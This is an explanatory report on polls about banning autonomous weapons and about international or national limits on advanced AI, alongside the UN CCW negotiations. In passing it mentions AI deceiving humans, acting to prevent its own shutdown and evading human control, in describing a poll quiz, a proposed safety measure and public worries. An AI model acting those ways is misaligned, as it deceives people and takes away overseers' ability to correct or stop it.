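# Public opinion polls on autonomous weapons bans and international AI treaties

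## What are people asked to support, and how are the polls made?

Since 2017, campaign groups, research institutes and polling companies have surveyed the public on whether armies should use weapons that choose and attack their own targets, and on whether governments should sign international agreements on artificial intelligence. The best-known surveys are a series by the polling company Ipsos for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Groups worried about the safety of advanced AI have since commissioned their own polls. Campaigners often quote the results as evidence that people want binding international law. Whether they are right depends on the questions, which differ more than the headlines suggest.

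An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Polls also use the terms "lethal autonomous weapons system", "fully autonomous weapon" and "killer robot". Newspapers use much the same definition. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes systems that engage targets "without requiring separate human authorization for each attack". A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot watches a screen and decides when to fire is not, however much software it carries.

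Press coverage often blurs this line. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) writes of the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine and several other wars. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gives a more cautious account, in which activists say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few instances, but widespread use has not begun. The definition also covers weapons that survey respondents probably don't picture when they hear "killer robot", such as the ship-mounted guns that navies have for decades set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

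### Three proposals that polls run together

A person can oppose the use of autonomous weapons without holding any particular view about the law.

People who want a treaty banning autonomous weapons usually also believe that states can reach an agreement, that it will hold, and that their own country should join even if a rival stays out. Many people could find these weapons repugnant and still think a ban naive because they expect the other side to cheat. There is also a middle position, which is roughly the one taken in diplomacy. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reports, which would mean outlawing some autonomous weapons and limiting the use of others. A poll that offers only a total ban or no ban leaves that position out.

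A treaty on advanced AI in general might instead slow or stop the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks. This has little to do with weapons. An autonomous weapon can be a cheap drone with a modest image-recognition program, and a superintelligent system might never control a weapon. Support for a weapons ban is therefore poor evidence of support for an AI treaty, and vice versa.

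### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A binding rule creates a legal duty. It can be a treaty between states or a national law that applies to companies. A voluntary commitment is a promise by states or companies that creates no legal duty.

For example, the 1995 protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently legally binds the states that have joined it. By contrast, more than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They promise, among other things, to keep their military AI within international law and to be able to deactivate systems that go wrong. A state that ignores the declaration may embarrass itself, but it violates no treaty.

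The European Union's AI Act is binding on companies. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 2026, is voluntary and does not legally require the companies that joined it to keep their promises.

A binding rule isn't necessarily strict or even enforced. A treaty can have many loopholes, while companies sometimes keep promises that aren't binding. A binding rule on AI also may not cover weapons. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so a European who supports "strong laws on AI" could be endorsing a law that doesn't cover military weapons. When pollsters ask only about "international rules" or "an agreement", respondents have to decide for themselves whether that means a binding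 treaty or an informal understanding.

### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, including one that bans blinding lasers. According to ABC News, 128 countries have ratified the convention, and they make decisions by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

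The consensus rule explains the odd language of the talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reports that in 2023 states told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts write down what a treaty might contain without any agreement that there would be one. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, repeatedly revised a draft known as the "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed that same month on a text that defines these weapons.

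The convention's Review Conference then met in Geneva in November 2026. Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of that year, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how changes in wording, some of a single word, weakened the text. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", and during the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia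 reportedly objected to both the negotiating and the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting took place behind closed doors, so the details deserve some caution. ABC News confirms the outcome and quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called it a "significant achievement" while granting that the glass might be half empty.

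The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed on 1 December 2025 with 164 states in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining. It was the full Assembly's third such vote, after those of December 2023 and December 2024. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, reports 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024.

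Other totals circulate because the First Committee, which includes all member states, votes on each resolution before the Assembly does. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the committee's vote of November 2025, which was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, online by the end of October 2026, probably refers to the committee's next round of voting. The states that opposed or abstained matter more than their number suggests. For the committee's first vote, in 2023, CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Russia and India among the five states against, and China, Israel and Türkiye among the eight that abstained.

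A government can also vote for these resolutions without supporting a ban. The 2025 text calls for the CCW to finish its draft elements with a view to future negotiations, which a government can support while opposing nearly any treaty that might result.

### Why campaigners pay for polls

A commissioned poll is one that an organisation pays for and a polling company carries out. If any government can veto a treaty in Geneva, campaigners need to persuade governments at home, and a commissioned poll can give them a figure to show ministers and journalists that most voters agree with them.

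The legal reason is the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to cover situations that the new laws of war had failed to foresee. It provides that in cases that treaties do not cover, civilians and soldiers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Later treaties repeat the clause, and the CCW has a version in its preamble.

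Campaigners, notably Human Rights Watch, argue that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them, and that public conscience is therefore relevant to whether the weapons are acceptable. They treat opinion polls as evidence of public conscience. If large majorities in many countries reject the weapons, they argue, states have a legal as well as a moral reason to prohibit them.

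Critics dispute each step. The UN General Assembly affirmed in its 2025 resolution that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, so existing law does cover them to some extent. Many lawyers read the clause narrowly, as a reminder that custom still protects people when a treaty has gaps. On that reading, public conscience alone cannot make a weapon illegal, though it may still be a good reason to write a new treaty.

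The step from polls to conscience looks like the weakest in the legal argument. "Conscience" suggests a considered moral judgement, but a survey answer may take eight seconds. If people would answer differently after hearing one counter-argument, it is unclear which answer the clause is supposed to protect. So even people who fully accept the legal argument need good polls.

### How to read the numbers

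Polls differ in how they choose respondents. A random sample gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection. The pollster might dial random telephone numbers or write to random addresses, which is slow and expensive, and most of the people contacted never reply. Many commissioned polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys, usually for a small reward.

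Pollsters then weight the answers. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 600 women and 400 men, in a country with equal numbers of each. The pollster counts each woman as 0.83 of a person and each man as 1.25, so that each sex makes up half of the weighted sample. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster has measured and for which population figures exist, typically age, sex, region and education. If panel members are keener on technology than people who match them on these traits, the weighted result will still overstate the public's enthusiasm for technology. Online panels also overrepresent educated city-dwellers in countries where many people are offline, which is a problem for surveys that compare dozens of countries.

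Some panel members barely read the questions. When the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 per cent of adults under 30 said yes. Careless respondents seem to favour "yes", so they will inflate support for a ban in polls where "yes" means "ban it".

The margin of error covers none of this. It measures only the luck of the draw in a random sample. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95 per cent margin is

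1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In a random sample of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. For the difference between two such polls it is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 52 to 55 per cent may be due to chance. Pollsters often print a similar figure for opt-in panels, but they have to assume that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample.

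It also matters who paid for a poll, because the sponsor usually chooses the topics, has a say in the wording and can decide which results to publish. A poll isn't false just because its sponsor has a cause, and polling companies have reputations to protect. But the full questionnaire is worth checking, including whatever respondents read just before the question that made the headline.

Wording can have a large but subtle effect on answers. A survey would be one-sided if it explained that killer robots could slaughter civilians by mistake and then asked whether the UN should ban them. A balanced version would add an argument against a ban, perhaps that such weapons could spare soldiers' lives or that hostile states will build them anyway. Balance is difficult because somebody has to choose the arguments and can easily pair a strong one with a weak one. Pollsters can avoid some of this guesswork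 with a framing experiment, in which they give different wording or information to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

Results also depend on whether a poll offers a "don't know" option and how it reports those answers. If 45 per cent support a treaty, 25 per cent oppose it and 30 per cent don't know, leaving out the undecided raises support to 64 per cent without anyone changing their mind. A survey with no "don't know" option pushes undecided people to pick a side, and nobody can tell afterwards which respondents were undecided.

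That last problem is serious on this topic, since few people have followed the talks in Geneva. Respondents will give opinions on things they have never heard of. In a well-known experiment from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Autonomous weapons do exist, and someone who first hears of them from a pollster can still sincerely dislike the idea. But an answer formed on the spot depends heavily on the question's wording and is more likely to change when the wording does.

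## How many people oppose autonomous weapons, and how firm is their view?

The best-known figures come from Ipsos, which put one question to people in more than twenty countries in January 2017, late 2018 and the winter of 2020–21. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, along with a short definition that distinguished these systems from current drones. Ipsos then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that the wording was the same all three times.

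| Fieldwork | Countries | People | Oppose | Support | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 24 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The first sample size is doubtful. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* gives a total of 11,500, but the country samples it describes would add up to about 18,000.

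The totals match a simple average of the national results, in which Hungary counts for as much as India, so they don't mean that six in ten people worldwide oppose these weapons. This can be checked against the full country table in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019). The set of countries also changed between surveys. The 2017 survey left out Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, as Human Rights Watch (2019) noted, and included Saudi Arabia, which was missing in 2018. Without the three newcomers, the 2018 average is still 61 per cent. Losing Saudi Arabia could explain a point or two at most, so the change in countries doesn't account for most of the rise from 56 per cent.

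Total opposition stayed flat after 2018, but it changed considerably in some countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reports that opposition rose in 13 of the 26 countries that Ipsos had surveyed before, by as much as 16 points in Brazil. Comparing its figures with those from 2018 shows that opposition fell in eleven others, which the report doesn't mention. France dropped from 59 to 47 per cent, and South Korea and the Netherlands each lost nine points. Some of these changes are noise. For a sample of 500 people, Ipsos put the uncertainty at 6.5 points either way after weighting, so a nine-point change between two such samples is about the most that chance could produce. The changes in Brazil and France, where the samples were 1,000 people, are too big to be explained by chance.

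In the last survey, opposition was strongest in Sweden (76 per cent), Turkey (73) and Hungary (70). India was the only country where a majority (56 per cent) supported autonomous weapons. Ipsos warns that ten of the 28 samples, including those from India and Turkey, are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, so the Indian result does not show what the rest of the country thinks.

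Human Rights Watch published slightly different numbers for the same survey, with 62 per cent opposed among "nearly 19,000" people. It lists the oldest age group as 50 to 64, while Ipsos lists 50 to 74, so it may have left out everyone over 64. That would explain the smaller sample but hardly the higher percentage, since older people are more opposed. The campaign's own figures for the 28 countries average 61.4 per cent. The one-point difference is not substantial, but Ipsos's version is probably the better one to quote.

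Ipsos also asked opponents to choose their reasons from a list. Of these, 66 per cent agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent thought they would be unaccountable, 42 per cent feared technical failures and 24 per cent thought they would be illegal. These reasons matter for how long the opposition will last, because better engineering could satisfy someone who worries about malfunctions but not someone who thinks a machine should never kill. Many respondents chose both reasons, and the results don't show which mattered more to them.

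### Opposing a weapon and wanting a ban

Ipsos asked about the use of autonomous weapons in war and did not mention a treaty, a ban or any other legal rule. The 61 per cent figure therefore does not measure support for a treaty, although some campaigners quote it as if it did.

In October 2019 the polling company YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country should "work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll. Human Rights Watch reported that 73 per cent said yes, 13 per cent said no, and 14 per cent were unsure or preferred not to answer. YouGov interviewed between 500 and 1,000 people in most of the countries and 2,047 in Germany. Support ranged from 60 per cent in Finland, where 28 per cent didn't know, to 81 per cent in Ireland. At the time, none of the ten governments was working for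 new international law on these weapons.

Eight of the ten countries also appear in the Ipsos surveys.

| Country | For working towards a ban (YouGov, 2019) | Opposed to use in war (Ipsos, 2018) | Opposed to use in war (Ipsos, 2020–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 80% | 68% | 59% |
| Hungary | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| Spain | 77% | 65% | 66% |
| Italy | 75% | 58% | 59% |
| Norway | 72% | – | 67% |
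| Switzerland | 72% | – | 60% |
| Belgium | 71% | 63% | 66% |
| Germany | 69% | 72% | 68% |

In every one of them, more people wanted a ban in 2019 than opposed the weapons' use a year later, by about ten points on average. This may be surprising, since supporting a ban might seem a more demanding position than opposing use.

The Netherlands has the widest gap, 80 per cent against 59, and several things probably contribute to it. Some Dutch people may have changed their minds, since opposition to use fell between the two Ipsos surveys, but even the 2018 figure is 12 points below the YouGov one. The undecided matter more, because 26 per cent of Dutch respondents in the last Ipsos survey had no opinion on using the weapons, and a person who can't decide about a weapon may still want the government to try for a ban as a precaution. "Work towards" is also a weak commitment, with no mention of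 what the Netherlands would give up or what happens if Russia refuses to sign. Any careless "yes" answers would have counted as support for a ban, and the two companies drew on different pools of people. No experiment has separated these causes, so the 21-point gap doesn't measure any one of them.

### When people hear the case against

Respondents to the YouGov question heard no argument against a ban, which is an obvious weakness. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland instead gives people a briefing and arguments on both sides, all reviewed by experts from each camp, before asking their opinion. In February 2024 it surveyed 3,610 registered American voters. Its *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 81 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty prohibiting the development of autonomous weapons,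 with an international agency to enforce it. Support was only slightly lower among Republicans (77 per cent) than among Democrats (85 per cent).

The program repeated the exercise in the summer of 2025 with 1,202 adults, and published how the arguments fared in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, among them that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could hand the advantage to enemies. The arguments in favour, such as the risk of the weapons getting out of control, convinced between 74 and 81 per cent. At least a third of the sample must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end 74 per cent backed the treaty, including 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats.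 (Since the total is lower than both, people who belong to neither party must have been less enthusiastic.)

This is the best evidence that Americans want a ban, because most respondents found the argument about enemies convincing and still supported the treaty. It is less clear whether support is falling. The drop from 81 to 74 per cent looks too large to be chance, but the first survey covered registered voters and the second covered all adults, and unregistered adults may care less about the issue. Both samples came from online panels. The program also didn't survey a comparison group that had read no arguments, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds because of the arguments.

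### Carpenter and Horowitz

Two American political scientists have disagreed on this question. One of them, Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans in 2013 how they felt about autonomous weapons. She reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that 55 per cent were opposed (nearly 40 per cent strongly), 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. The new campaign for a ban had the support of 53 per cent. When asked to explain their views in their own words, many of the unsure leaned towards caution ("Sounds like too much room for error", wrote one), while supporters most often hoped that the weapons would protect American troops.

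Michael Horowitz suspected that people would answer differently if they were given some context. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added a framing experiment, in which some respondents read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Among respondents who read no such claims, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more useful and when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to claim, under the Martens Clause, that the weapons offend the public conscience.

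Carpenter answered on Duck of Minerva that he had primed people toward the answers they gave. She argued that all his scenarios favoured the weapons and none had them malfunctioning or killing civilians, although her own respondents had named those fears. She added that an experiment about military usefulness couldn't measure conscience, because conscience means what people think is right, not what they would accept for an advantage. Even among his respondents who had read that the weapons were necessary and effective, half remained opposed.

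That last figure is a little odd, since 50 per cent is no lower than the 48 per cent who were opposed without any priming. Perhaps the two groups had different answer options. If the figures are comparable, though, the priming persuaded people who had been undecided but not those who were opposed, so the opposition would be firmer than Horowitz's conclusion suggests.

Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had tested whether context changes people's answers, which it did, and had not set out to measure the public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he expected such scenarios to increase the opposition. He also pointed out that a plain question is itself biased, because someone who dislikes all weapons will say no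 to autonomous ones and be counted as objecting to autonomy.

Carpenter has the stronger argument about conscience, because a scenario that stipulates the benefits and leaves out the harms can't reveal what people think on balance. But Horowitz's approach seems more useful for predicting politics, because a government that wanted these weapons would say repeatedly that they save soldiers' lives and that the enemy is building them. Some later evidence supports the point about enemies. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that those who saw more competition from other countries were also more likely to support autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, so it may only reflect that hawkish people hold both views.

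### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) described to 999 Americans a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander about to strike a suspected training camp in a village could send either a drone with a human pilot or one that chose its own target. Both options involved a strike, so a dislike of all weapons couldn't alone explain a preference for the piloted drone.

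Among respondents given no further information, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups read how often each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled, which implies a share of roughly 13 per cent. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds rose another tenfold, or to a share of about 60 per cent. Support rose little more when the piloted drone was much more likely to hit civilians, and about a third of respondents still preferred the human pilot.

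A person can prefer a piloted drone and still find the autonomous one acceptable, so the 7 per cent figure does not mean that 93 per cent oppose autonomous weapons. The shift is more informative. Most people seem to start from the belief that the autonomous drone will make more mistakes. A separate group of 300 guessed that it had a 55 per cent chance of misidentifying its target, against 37 per cent for the piloted one. When that belief is corrected, much of the aversion goes away. Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, even though lack of accountability was the second most common reason given by opponents in the Ipsos poll.

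The moral objection that two-thirds of Ipsos's opponents endorsed seems weaker than it sounds, at least when people have to weigh it against civilian deaths. It still has some force, since people who thought the two drones equally accurate mostly chose the piloted one, as did the third who held firm. But if autonomous weapons become clearly more accurate than soldiers, campaigners who have relied on the danger of malfunctions will have a problem. Rosendorf and colleagues advise them to combine that argument with the moral one.

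The same team, joined by Anja Dahlmann, ran a similar experiment, *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China to test whether the findings applied beyond Americans choosing how to strike terrorists. The Peace Research Center Prague summarised the results in 2026 in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people in much the same way in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three.

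### Nine countries in 2026

The most recent large survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers autonomous weapons alongside other military uses of AI. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people for the study in early 2026, in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The mildest was finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, and the most extreme was a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

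That last use was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the UK, at 3.89, compared with 4.15 in Germany, 4.31 in the United States and 5.06 in Taiwan. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the British average above it, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) British and German answers were widely spread, so averages near 4 don't mean that everyone was neutral. About a quarter of people in both countries gave no rating.

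Germans seem much less opposed to autonomous weapons in Jungherr and colleagues' survey than in Ipsos's 2020 poll, where 68 per cent were opposed. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion after four years of war in Ukraine, but the wording also changed. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield, with no people in sight and no civilians nearby. They expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled resistance.

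The same respondents also rated some general statements, and their answers were close to campaigners' views. On a 7-point scale of agreement, Germans averaged 6.17 for the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, and 5.65 for the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Many of them must have condemned the weapons in general but rated a particular one as passable. People do this with other principles too, and it needn't be hypocrisy, because they may not have been thinking of a machine that shoots at an invading army when they condemned killer robots.

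The strongest predictor of a favourable rating for the fully autonomous system was a belief that AI is good for society, for instance that it will help the economy or help governments handle crises. This belief was about four times as strong a predictor as principled opposition to machines that kill. A single survey can't establish that the relationship is causal, but if it is, people's experience of AI at work or on their phones could shift their opinion of autonomous weapons even if their views on war stay the same.

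## Do people want an international treaty on advanced AI?

Few polls on advanced AI mention a treaty. Most cover slowing AI down, regulating companies or banning superintelligence, and respondents have to guess whether one country or all countries would do this. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,128 American citizens about how AI affects areas of life ranging from job security to dating. None of the eleven questions it published concerned a treaty, a pause or a ban.

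The missing detail, whether countries would stop together or one would stop alone, matters because the consequences are very different. Someone who would support every laboratory in the world stopping work on superintelligence might still oppose their own country stopping first.

### Questions that mention other countries

The most direct question comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that argues for a more cautious approach to AI, drew its respondents from opt-in panels. It asked whether the United States should work with other countries on "shared safety standards for advanced AI", similar to the international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. Respondents first read an argument in favour (the risks cross borders, and companies could otherwise move to countries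 with weaker rules) and one against (an agreement could hold America back while China develops AI without restrictions). Fifty-five per cent supported the idea, 26 per cent opposed it and 19 per cent were unsure.

A majority was in favour even after reading about China, but this was the least popular of the eight policies that respondents could support or oppose, and it had the most opponents. "Shared standards" need not mean a treaty, and the two comparisons suggest quite different obligations. A government can depart from an international aviation standard if it notifies the others, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections.

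A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had put a similar choice to 1,002 registered voters. On AI regulation, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Support in the AI Policy Institute's survey was 17 points higher, at 68 per cent, excluding those who were unsure. The samples may explain some of the gap, since Fox's pollsters drew names at random from a national voter file, but the alternatives offered probably explain more. People who opposed the institute's proposal could only reject safety standards, whereas opponents of coordination in the Fox poll could choose independence, which is an attractive idea in American politics. Republicans supported shared standards by 49 per cent to 33 in the institute's survey, but six in ten chose independence in the Fox poll.

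Both results are well below the 74 per cent in the University of Maryland survey who backed a treaty on autonomous weapons enforced by an international agency. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans would rather advance AI with a broad coalition of allies than alone, but people could prefer this without wanting any limits on AI.

### A pause or a ban, but by whom?

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. YouGov then found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the question's wording, and 19 to 23 per cent opposed it.

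The Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, published a second appeal in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. At about the same time, the institute released a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), for which the polling company Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Sixty-four per cent wanted companies to hold off building superhuman AI, the poll's term for superintelligence, either permanently or until someone proves that it is safe and controllable.

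That figure combines the about 30 per cent who wanted superhuman AI never to exist and the 34 per cent who would accept it once it was shown to be safe. The pollster called both groups "not bought in", which matches the wording of the appeal.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions that respondents read first. The description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", which seems fair enough. But respondents also read that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks, and this may have alarmed some of them.

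Respondents then rated several approaches, and 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, so at least 37 per cent supported both. Someone could consistently support both, since a country could pause first and develop slowly later, but supporting a pause doesn't mean preferring it to every other approach. Some respondents may also have agreed with whatever they read. Among people who did worst on a quiz about AI's abilities, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 39 per cent supported unrestricted development.

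People who did well on the quiz were more cautious. Of the top scorers, 72 per cent were "not bought in" on superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those things have an obvious reason to be worried, so the quiz partly measured worry, and the result doesn't show that learning more about AI makes people want tighter limits.

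The poll doesn't establish who would carry out the pause. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national regulators a very close second. This may show openness to international control, but a scientific organisation isn't a treaty body, and respondents may have been reacting to "scientific" as much as to "international".

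In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73 per cent favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence and 60 per cent favoured prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. The first proposal may have been more popular because halting "quick development" could mean either stopping development or only slowing it. The poll also found that 74 per cent wanted to turn the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, into a regulator. That regulator could control what companies do in Britain, but most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China.

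The same limitation applies to a much-publicised American bill. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 23 September Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a plan to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls the agency a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

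Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, almost two weeks before the bill's unveiling. Respondents were presumably judging a short description, which can leave out the parts of a bill that people would dislike. An act of Congress also can't bind a company in Shanghai, even if it includes provisions on diplomacy. The 68 per cent is a sign that Americans would accept a binding national rule, but it is little evidence of whether they want a treaty.

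### Most people choose safety rules over a ban

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. The institute described three policies and asked respondents to choose between two at a time. The first would require companies to build in safety and security measures, including some to stop AI from evading human control. The second would temporarily ban building any system more powerful than today's, until research shows that such systems would be safe. The third would leave AI systems unregulated and make users responsible for anything illegal.

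| Choice | More popular | Less popular | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures or no regulation | Safety measures, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Safety measures or a ban | Safety measures, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that support among voters for a ban on more powerful AI was 63 per cent or 21 per cent, depending on the alternatives offered. A campaigner could truthfully cite the first figure and an AI company the second. The institute reads the 63 per cent as a rejection of having no rules more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, since the poll found the same pattern for data centres. While 57 per cent preferred a local ban to data centres with no AI-specific rules, only 38 per cent preferred a ban to data centres with safeguards.

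When asked simply to agree or disagree, 82 per cent of respondents in the same survey agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Yet only 21 per cent chose a similar proposal, a temporary ban, over safety measures. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, which probably inflated the 82 per cent. But many respondents may also have thought that the safety measures would be enough, since these were supposed to prevent AI from evading human control. Researchers who doubt that anyone knows how to write such a rule would say that this description overstated what the measures could achieve.

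The institute also presents its results as a test of wording. It lists eight ways of asking about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59 per cent, for letting government experts test models for national security risks, to 78 per cent, for mandatory safety measures over no regulation. Oversight won by a wide margin every time. But the questions set different policies against different alternatives, and everyone seems to have answered all of them, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording as a framing experiment would. All eight also concern American rules. Support for shared standards with other countries was lower, at 55 per cent.

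The institute's summary slightly overstates Republican support. According to a heading, more than 65 per cent of Republicans support every oversight measure, but the chart below it omits government-led safety standards, which 61 per cent support, and the international standards, which 49 per cent support.

Other polls suggest that slowing AI development is the more popular wish. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People who want a slower pace might support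 a treaty, a national law or longer testing by companies, but they might also want the government to leave AI alone and hope that progress slows by itself.

### What if the price is falling behind China?

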